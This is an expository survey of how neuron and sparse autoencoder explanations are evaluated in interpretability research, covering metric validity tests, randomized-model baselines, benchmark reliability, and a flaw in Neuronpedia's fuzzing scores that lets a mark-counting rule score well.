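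In 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs that the researchers checked in BERT, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four datasets. By chance, only 1.7% of pairs would show this pattern in a single dataset, and almost none would show it in all four. The study therefore doesn't show that BERT's neurons are meaningless, but the researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

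### What lower activations contain

A neuron also affects the output when its activation is moderate. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. They then added up the effects, starting with the images that activated the neuron most.

| Share of images, strongest first | Share of the neuron's total effect |
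|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

The top 100 images matter about 7.6 times as much per image as the average, so they are a sensible place to start. But an explanation that covers only those images leaves more than 98% of the effect unexplained.

A neuron's lower activations can also have a different meaning from its highest ones. One neuron's highest activations came from snow and skiing, and its lower ones from dog-like animals. Another responded to birds at every level, but the kind of bird varied with the level. La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's activations into several ranges, searched for the best formula in each, and found that the kinds of label changed with the range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that in language models, most neurons with several meanings have a typical activation range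 for each, with limited overlap, though some neurons' ranges overlap completely.

### Putting the metrics in one framework

By 2025, researchers were grading neuron explanations in many ways, often without saying why they had chosen a particular score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that the evaluations in 19 studies have the same basic form. Each compares a neuron's activations on a set of inputs with labels for whether the concept is present in each input. The evaluations differ in who or what supplies the labels, whether the labels apply to whole inputs, pixels or words, which inputs the researchers use, and which metric compares the activations with the labels. Because the evaluations share this form, the researchers could test 18 metrics under the same conditions.

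They illustrate the problem with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical neuron is active on the first three, so the correct description is "pet".

| Description | Pictures it fits | "Recall" | "Precision" | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| Cat | 1 | 1/3 | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| Pet | 3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Animal | 6 | 3/3 | 3/6 | 3/6 |

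For a neuron that represents "pet", recall gives the same score to "pet" and "animal", which is too broad, while precision gives the same score to "pet", "dog" and "cat", though the last two are too narrow. Only IoU scores "pet" higher than all three alternatives.

In this paper, recall is the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the concept. Gale and colleagues call that share precision, as many people would, so the butterfly unit's 59 out of 60 is precision in their paper and recall in this one. The name depends on whether one uses the description to predict the neuron's activity (recall) or the neuron to detect the concept (precision). IoU and F1 are the same either way because they treat the two lists alike.

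### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

The two tests generalize the pets example. Both start with a neuron and its correct concept, which is present in m of n inputs.

- **Missing labels:** Remove each of the m positive labels with probability 1/2. The concept is now too narrow.
- **Extra labels:** Keep all m labels, and add one to each of the other inputs with probability m / (n − m). This doubles the expected number of labels, so the concept is now too broad.

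In both cases, a valid metric should give the altered concept a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues put all the metrics on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passed if its score dropped by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. They ran the tests on real units in eight settings, covering vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The table gives results for 12 of the metrics on the real units.

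| Metric | Detected missing labels | Detected extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
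| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | Fail |

AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. Of the other six metrics, four failed and two gave inconclusive results.

Recall scored exactly 0% because adding labels can never lower it. This matters because recall is perhaps the most common way to evaluate neuron explanations. Researchers show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits. The method is popular partly because nobody has to label the other inputs.

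Random labels may not resemble real mistakes, since a person who describes a dog neuron too broadly writes "animal", not "dogs and some arbitrary other pictures". Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether this matters by replacing the random labels with real broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Some percentages changed a lot, but broadly the same metrics passed and failed.

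### Why rare concepts defeat accuracy and AUC

Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 10 inputs out of 10,000 that contain its concept. If we wrongly label 10 other inputs as containing the concept, half of the 20 positive labels are false, and IoU drops from 1 to 10/20 = 0.5.

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the neuron and label agree. They still agree on 9,990 of the 10,000 inputs, so accuracy drops only to 0.999. AUC is the probability that a random input that activates the neuron ranks above a random one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. Here, inputs with the label rank above those without it. Of the 9,990 inactive inputs, 9,980 lack the label and 10 have it, so those 10 tie with the active inputs. The AUC is therefore (9,980 + 5) / 9,990, or about 0.9995.

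Both scores depend mostly on the thousands of inputs where the neuron is inactive. When Oikarinen and colleagues simulated concepts that appear in more than 10% of inputs, almost every metric except recall was sensitive to the extra labels. As concepts became rarer than that, the metrics that failed the test gradually lost this sensitivity. This is a serious problem in practice because many neurons are rarely active, and researchers train SAE features to be rarely active too.

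### Top-and-random sampling

Correlation passed both tests easily on the full data but failed when half of the test items came from the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. Researchers use this kind of sample in autointerpretability scoring because running the language model on every input would take a lot of compute.

Suppose a neuron is active on 200 of 100,000 inputs, and its description fits those 200 plus another 200 on which the neuron is inactive. Across all the inputs, the correlation between the description and the neuron's activity is about 0.71, while a perfect description would score 1. Oikarinen and colleagues sampled 25 items from the top 0.2% and 25 at random. In a sample like this, the description fits all 25 top items, and each random item has only a 0.2% chance of being one of the 200 mistakes. About 95% of samples therefore contain no mistakes, and the description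 looks perfect.

When a sample consists mostly of the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, a description's score on it behaves much like recall, because the sample contains so few inputs that could show the description is too broad. Researchers can still oversample the strongest inputs if they weight each item afterward to correct for it. Another inexpensive option is to have people measure recall on the strongest inputs and precision on newly generated inputs that contain the concept, then combine the two into an F1 score.

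### IoU passed, but the threshold is still a problem

Passing the two tests doesn't make a metric good. Cosine similarity passed, but its score on a second test fell from about 0.9 to below 0.05 when the researchers added 1 to every activation in one model, a change with no functional importance. The other metrics' scores didn't change.

This second test used units with a known concept, mostly final-layer neurons, which each represent a class. It measured how consistently a metric scores correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 as the best result. Correlation scored highest (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and IoU and F1 (both 0.81). Precision scored 0.80 despite failing the missing-labels test, and recall scored 0.67. Neurons in the middle of a network may behave differently, so these rankings are weaker evidence than the pass-or-fail results.

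The evidence for Network Dissection is mixed. Its overlap score is one of the few metrics that passed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, and it is much better than reading the strongest examples. But they didn't use a fixed 0.5% activation threshold or test the 0.04 cutoff for overlap. They tuned the threshold for each metric on a separate group of neurons, and still had trouble finding one that worked well for all neurons.

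One threshold can't suit every neuron. For example, a neuron might be active on all dogs and nothing else, with dogs appearing in 5% of the inputs. A threshold that keeps the top 0.5% of activations keeps only a tenth of the dogs, so "dog" gets an IoU of 0.1. If that tenth happens to be the poodles, "poodle" gets an IoU of 1, although the neuron is active on every dog. Correlation avoids this error because it uses the activations without a threshold.

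## Do sparse autoencoder scores detect learned features?

Researchers now mostly try to label SAE features rather than single neurons. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so people judge it mostly by average scores. These scores are evidence about what a model learned only if they drop when there is nothing learned to find. Several barely drop when researchers randomize the model or parts of the SAE.

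### The objective and its four scores

An SAE takes an activation vector x from one layer of a model. Its encoder turns x into a long list of feature activations z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

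L = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ, which penalizes using many features at once. Suppose x = 3d₁ + 2d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1. Using both features leaves no reconstruction error, so the total loss is 5λ. Using only d₁ leaves an error of 4, so the total loss is 4 + 3λ. Using both therefore gives a lower loss when λ is below 2.

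Newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps only the k largest activations for each token, BatchTopK applies the same limit across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

The objective does not account for meaning or for what the model does with x. The hope that the directions match the model's own concepts comes from the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using only a few directions at a time.

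Two papers from 2023, one by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and one by Cunningham and colleagues, made SAEs popular. They applied SAEs to small transformers and found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. Four scores have since become usual:

- **L0** is the average number of active features per token.
- **Explained variance** is 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖². It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average activation.
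- **Loss recovered** measures how well the model still predicts text when x̂ replaces x. If the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 11.0 with zeros in place of x, and 3.4 with x̂, the score is 1 − 0.4/8.0 = 0.95.
- **The average autointerpretability score** covers a sample of features.

L0 is often set before training, and explained variance is the reconstruction term of the training objective on a different scale, so good values of either mostly show that training worked. Only the autointerpretability score concerns meaning, and it compares a feature with text, not with the model's computation.

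### SAEBench

Free software made training and scoring SAEs routine. Libraries such as dictionary_learning train SAEs, Delphi computes autointerpretability scores, and SAEBench, a public test suite, puts many scores in one place. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls SAEBench the de facto standard and describes how it guides research. Researchers propose a small change to the SAE design and show that it improves the scores, and later work builds on the design that scores best. If the scores are mostly noise, that design is chosen mostly by chance.

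Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The autointerpretability score was quite repeatable, with a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. The Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) score was much less repeatable. TPP switches off the features that matter most to a classifier for one class, such as a profession, and compares the damage to that classifier with the damage to classifiers for other classes. With 50 features switched off, the mean score was 0.094, and two SAEs' scores had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

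TPP and a related score, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), also failed a more basic test. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as the SAE trained, so by these scores an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On synthetic data with known features, SCR was negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality when many features were switched off.

Chanin then trained four similar SAE designs, three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores could clearly distinguish differences between the designs from random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different design came out best in each of the three training runs. The most reliable score was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets, compared with 5 in SAEBench's original version. Sparse probing trains a simple classifier on a few SAE features to detect a concept.

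Autointerpretability scores were fairly repeatable, but Chanin could not check their validity on synthetic data, which contain no natural language to describe. The best evidence on their validity comes from untrained models.

### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of the models:

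1. The normal trained model.
2. A model with random numbers in every weight matrix, drawn to have the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
3. The same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place.
4. The model as it was before any training.
5. A control, in which the trained model receives new random numbers for each token every time, so that the same word never has the same vector twice.

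Each SAE had 64 times as many features as activation dimensions, with 32 features active at a time. For each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model described 100 randomly chosen features and then used the descriptions to judge where the features were active.

The scores for the randomized models were much closer to the trained model's than to the control's. Explained variance and other reconstruction scores showed broadly the same pattern, and the results held when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text. The exception is loss recovered, which is meaningless for a random model because the model predicts text very poorly with or without the SAE.

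For example, one feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on the word "trainers" in sentences about tennis clubs, medical simulators and Asics shoes. The feature responds to the token, whatever it means in context. A random network keeps tokens distinct enough for an SAE to find them.

Heap and colleagues give an argument for why this could happen. If an activation is a sparse sum x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse coefficients z but new directions. In toy experiments, random networks also made Gaussian noise look sparser, so they may create some sparse structure as well as preserve it.

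The trained models' features did differ from the randomized models' features, but the standard scores didn't reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activations were spread over the vocabulary. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. For trained models, the average rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. For randomized models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. In the largest model, only the trained version had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

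The autointerpretability score did fall sharply in the later layers of a 1-billion-parameter model when the SAE had been trained on only a million tokens of text. But it hardly changed for SAEs so small that their explained variance was clearly worse.

The paper's title changed in revision from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The new title is a claim about the scores, and the revised text adds that SAEs may still capture things that only trained models have. This position is better supported, but "do not distinguish" is a little strong for a result that the abstract limits to "many settings".

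A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarized the replies of several interpretability researchers, who accepted the results but thought the autointerpretability procedure partly explained them. That seems right, and is also a reason to distrust scores from the same procedure on trained models.

### Do the features come back?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Again, features from a random model could get high autointerpretability scores. But another score clearly separated the random model from the trained one. To calculate it, the researchers trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, and checked how often each feature of one SAE had a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in the others.

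For the trained GPT-2, about 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in almost none. For the random GPT-2, the stable share fell sharply. Removing stable features from the trained model damaged its predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features. The larger number roughly compensates for unstable features being active less often.

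Stability is a form of reliability, so a stable feature may still not mean what its description says. Stability scores can also miss real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different SAEs occupy roughly the same region of the activation space, which suggests that each SAE divides up that region differently. They reproduced the effect with artificial data, where the SAEs found the right region but not the individual features that generated the data. The older design with the λ penalty was the most stable they tested, with up to 81% stable features, but it reconstructed activations less well than TopK at similar sparsity.

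### Good reconstruction without the true features

Heap and colleagues randomized the model, while *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the SAE itself, first on synthetic activations with known features. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then gave four SAE designs the correct number of features and L0, values nobody would know for a real model.

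When every true feature was equally common, three SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. A feature counted as found if its cosine similarity with an SAE direction was above 0.8. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9%, so the task was solvable.

In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which arranges its features in nested levels) recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the features those three recovered were among the most common.

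Uneven feature frequencies partly explain this result. The most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain a lot of variance without finding the rest. But this can't explain the result in the first version, where all features were equally common. There, the three designs evidently found another set of directions that reconstructs the data fairly well.

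These features were independent, unlike real ones, so Korznikov and colleagues also tried SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. TopK again recovered features best, and the others again had high explained variance but poorer recovery.

### Partly frozen SAEs

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and on Llama-3-8B. They compared normal SAEs with three restricted kinds:

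- In a **frozen decoder** SAE, the feature directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns.
- In a **frozen encoder** SAE, the encoder weights stay random while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- In a **soft-frozen decoder** SAE, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or higher. The encoder learns freely.

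The abstract reports that the baselines match normal SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The editing test measures whether one fact about a subject can be changed without altering others, such as changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French.

The table shows BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active features. The baseline results are from the best baseline for each score, which isn't always the same one.

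| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

No single baseline matches the normal SAE on everything. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly at editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is well behind on probing, especially with five features.

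The word "match" also overstates the overall result. Across layers and models, normal SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on single-feature probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. Each comparison used only three training runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that performance is equal.

The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, even the normal SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen SAE for Llama scored 0.485 on editing even though it explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing. The close scores in those settings mostly show that neither the normal nor the frozen SAEs edited facts very well.

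Still, random feature directions reach a probing accuracy of 0.69, which is a good reason not to treat 0.72 as proof that features were learned. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

### Is the soft-frozen baseline random?

The interpretability and editing results depend on the soft-frozen decoder, which is much less random than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which lets it turn by up to about 37 degrees. It can become 0.8 times its starting value plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction, so it can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any concept. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

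Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen direction reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a given concept is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. This is a good argument that the directions can't align closely with the concepts. It doesn't show that a cosine similarity of 0.6 is too low to be useful, particularly with an encoder that can learn when each feature should be active.

They also tried stricter limits. Comparing those results with those from the fully frozen decoder with the same kind of starting values tests the objection fairly directly.

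| Minimum cosine with the start | Explained variance | Probing, 1 feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (normal SAE) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize how little probing and editing scores change as the constraint tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. But going from 0.95 to 1 lowers explained variance by 0.26 and the editing score by 0.12, much more than all the earlier tightening did. Small learned movements evidently account for much of the performance on reconstruction and editing, so the soft-frozen SAE is not a random baseline for either. This objection does not apply to single-feature probing, where fully random directions do as well as partly learned ones.

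The directions in normal SAEs also stay fairly close to their starting values early in training. After 10% of training, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.82, against a final 0.86, while its directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting values. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs may score well without discovering new directions. It could equally mean that a limit of 0.8 barely restricts SAEs during the part of training when they improve most.

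*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) comes closest to an outside test. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, including two with soft-frozen decoders, and measured how much the model's output changed when each feature was removed. When every SAE was measured at the same tokens, Noël found little or no sign that particular features mattered more in one SAE than in another. This is consistent with soft-frozen SAEs learning much the same things as normal ones, but the test covered only 93 features in one model and 53 in another.

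Like Heap and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues later narrowed their claim. The first abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The ICML 2026 version concludes that current metrics are not enough to establish that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The experiments support the second conclusion much better than the first.

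### Are SAEs useful anyway?

An SAE could be useful even if its scores are poor evidence of learned features, so several groups compared SAEs with simpler tools on practical tasks in 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al.) trained classifiers on a model's activations in four difficult situations: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE features sometimes helped on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

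AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared ways of steering a model's output and detecting concepts in its activations. SAEs did worse than simple baselines at both, and prompting was the best steering method tested. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAE-based classifiers were worse than ordinary linear ones at detecting harmful intent in prompts. The team also gave SAE research a lower priority.

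These results are compatible with the high scores because most SAE scores compare one SAE with another, so they can keep improving while every SAE remains worse than a simple alternative. The tests also helped improve how SAEs are scored, since the 113-dataset probing test that Chanin found most reliable is based on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues.

Later findings have been more positive. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on Stanford's website, mentions a reply to AxBench whose title states that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses SAEs to map a model's activations as a whole, without relying on what any one feature means. The results were nearly identical for SAEs with different starting weights, even though their individual features differed. Using the method to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B produced small practical gains.

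### A proposal from October 2026

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that the existing scores are ad hoc because nobody first specified what a good set of features is for. They propose that features should work as basic units for explanations, and from this they derive five criteria: no duplicate features, no missing concepts, one concept per feature, no unused features, and few active features per input.

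They also object to simple averages, because a few features contribute a disproportionate share of the activation. In the hundreds of SAEs they evaluated, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and for more than 30% in some SAEs. Their new metric, DAME, takes this into account.

Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features, and ten of them supply 30% of the activation. If those ten score 0.6 for interpretability and the rest score 0.9, the simple average is about 0.90, while an average weighted by activation is 0.81. Zhang and Wang found this problem in real SAEs, where the dominant features were systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the others.

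Weighting features by their use seems like a clear improvement for tracing a model's computation, but a feature's share of the activation is only a proxy for its effect on the output. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their criteria don't suffice for causal claims. The criteria also don't require that the model has learned anything. An SAE with one clean feature for each token could do well on most of them, and an SAE can find such features in a random transformer.

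## Can an automated explanation score be earned without the explanation?

The autointerpretability score, which can be computed in several ways, grades a description by how well a language model can use it to predict a unit's activity. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) showed that on one large public collection, a rule that only counts marked words predicted activity better than the language models did.

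### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI. It has three steps:

1. Show GPT-4 texts in which a neuron was active, with the activation at each token, and ask for a short description.
2. Give GPT-4 the description and some texts without the activations, and ask how active the neuron would be at each token.
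3. Correlate the predictions with the real activations.

The result is the **simulation score**. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the actual activations. Scale doesn't matter, so predictions of 1, 2 and 3 for activations of 10, 20 and 30 score 1.

OpenAI released the code together with explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, though OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority scored poorly.

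Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to predict a number for every token. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI released a library, sae-auto-interp, with two cheaper scores that need only yes-or-no answers:

- For **detection**, the scoring model reads the description and several texts, and picks out the texts that activate the feature.
- For **fuzzing**, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scoring model judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

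EleutherAI estimated that either of these would cost $125 per million features with GPT-4o mini, compared with $4,700 for simulation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, also gave a statistical reason for the change. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so they argued that a good description should mainly separate active texts from inactive ones.

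The library later became delphi. Its package page, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, gives an example command that uses detection. Neuronpedia, a website where people browse features and their explanations, still runs a modified copy of the older sae-auto-interp.

EleutherAI tested the new scores before releasing them. The average of detection and fuzzing correlated with simulation at 0.61, and the team included random descriptions as a control. Fuzzing became a standard score even though the team also reported that it "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples", meaning active texts in which the code had deliberately marked the wrong tokens.

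A description that scores high may also not be the one a person wants. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a forum post that calls delphi the current standard for labeling SAE features, reports that human experts' descriptions scored 58%, while delphi's scored 84%. The post cites this as weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores. The experts may instead have been describing something the score doesn't reward, since EleutherAI had noted that people don't always write descriptions with these scores in mind.

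### An early warning about high scores

A few months after OpenAI released its explanations, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the best in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, sampling from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences that fit the description and separately collected sentences that activated the neuron.

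The neurons were active on only 64% of the sentences that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the sentences that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" was inactive on a sentence about Thursday but active on one about Philadelphia. The average F1 score was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real descriptions contained information, but much less than a score above 0.8 suggests.

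The sample was partly the cause. OpenAI's score used ten texts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Such a sample rarely reveals that a description is too broad, as Oikarinen and colleagues also found.

Among the 300 explanations, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score. This is limited evidence against the score because all 300 had scored between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range over which correlations tend to be weak. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero, while the simulation score depends mostly on strong activations. Their result is good evidence that a high simulation score doesn't make a description accurate across a neuron's whole activation range, but it doesn't show that the score is useless for telling good descriptions from terrible ones.

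### Does a feature get the same score twice?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested the reliability of four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which measures whether a feature's highest activations all come from texts that fit the description. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

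- the collection of texts (four options);
- the random draw of ten example texts from a feature's top 100 (five draws);
- the language model that writes the description (two models);
- the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases).

They also compared three SAE designs while keeping everything else fixed.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

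ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Suppose the features' typical scores have a variance of 0.04, and repeated scores for the same feature have a variance of 0.01. The ICC is then 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. If the features were more alike, with a variance of only 0.0025, the same amount of noise would give an ICC of 0.2. The researchers treat values below 0.5 as poor. These are the results for Pythia:

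| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Describing model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

(An estimated ICC can fall slightly below zero when the true value is around zero.)

Changing the texts could justifiably change the score, because a feature might have a clearer meaning in Wikipedia articles than in code. But a random draw or a paraphrase should make little difference. Fuzzing did badly even with paraphrases, which suggests that it depends on wording as well as meaning.

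A feature's simulation score can depend heavily on the draw. In all five draws, the language model described one Pythia feature in nearly the same words, as algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the feature's simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729, 0.498, −0.008 and −0.177. Its detection score was 0.650 every time. Detection scores generally varied little between features, which partly explains detection's low ICC for random draws.

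The researchers also estimated how much each choice contributed to the total variance. For simulation on Pythia, their main text attributes 59% to the random draw and less than 7% to the SAE design. A table in the appendix gives 50% and 2%, but the draw contributes far more than the design in both. The four procedural choices together contributed more than SAE design for every score on both models.

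There are reasons to doubt the exact size of the draw effect. The average simulation score over all features changed a lot between draws, and in almost the same way for both models:

| Average simulation score | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

If each feature had its own independent sample, these differences should mostly cancel out over 150 or more features, so something common to all the features must have changed with the draw. My best guess is a shared random seed that picked the same ranks from every feature's top 100, though the paper doesn't discuss this. The simulation prompt printed in the appendix also asks for one number per text, while the original method asks for one per token. If the researchers used that prompt, each correlation had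 far fewer data points and would be noisier.

For simulation scoring, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as two random sets would. A shift common to all features can't fully explain this, because it would leave their ranking unchanged. It therefore seems like a bad idea to pick out a model's "most interpretable" features from a single run.

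Averages over many features can still be repeatable. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across the five draws. Chanin likewise found that SAEBench's average autointerpretability score hardly changed between random seeds. The share for SAE design may be small because the three designs are about equally interpretable, rather than because the scores are at fault.

### Counting marks instead of reading

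A reliable score can still be poor evidence that a description is right. If the code builds test items in a way that reveals the answers in every run, a scorer could exploit this to get the same high score each time, and a study of how much scores vary wouldn't detect the problem. Chen checked for this by scoring the items with rules that use neither the description nor the text. The tests on random transformers instead kept the descriptions but removed what the model had learned.

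The largest dataset was a set of 1,001 fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia for 500 SAE features of GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 texts on which the feature is active and 5 on which it is inactive, each 17 tokens long. Neuronpedia's code marks them as follows:

1. In an active text, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text.
2. It counts all the tokens with any activation in the active texts, takes the average per text, and rounds up to get a number n.
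3. In an inactive text, it marks n tokens at random positions.

The count in step 2 includes weakly active tokens, which step 1 leaves unmarked. Inactive texts therefore get more marks on average (3.6) than active texts (1.9).

Suppose a feature responds to words about going back. In "The army had to retreat at dawn", its activation is 10 on "retreat", 2 on "to" and zero elsewhere. The cutoff is 3, so the code marks only "retreat". But two tokens had nonzero activations, so n is 2 and the code marks two tokens in the inactive text.

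| Text, with marked tokens in bold | Marks | Do the marks fit the feature? |
|---|---|---|
| The army had to **retreat** at dawn | 1 | Yes |
| The choir **sang** two **short** songs | 2 | No |

Anyone who knows that n is 2 can answer correctly without knowing what the feature responds to, by saying "no" when there are two marks and "yes" otherwise. In one real run, every active text had one mark and every inactive text had two, so this rule was right on all 25 texts.

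Chen measured performance by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of active texts answered "yes" and the share of inactive texts answered "no". Always answering "yes" scores 0.5, even if most texts are active.

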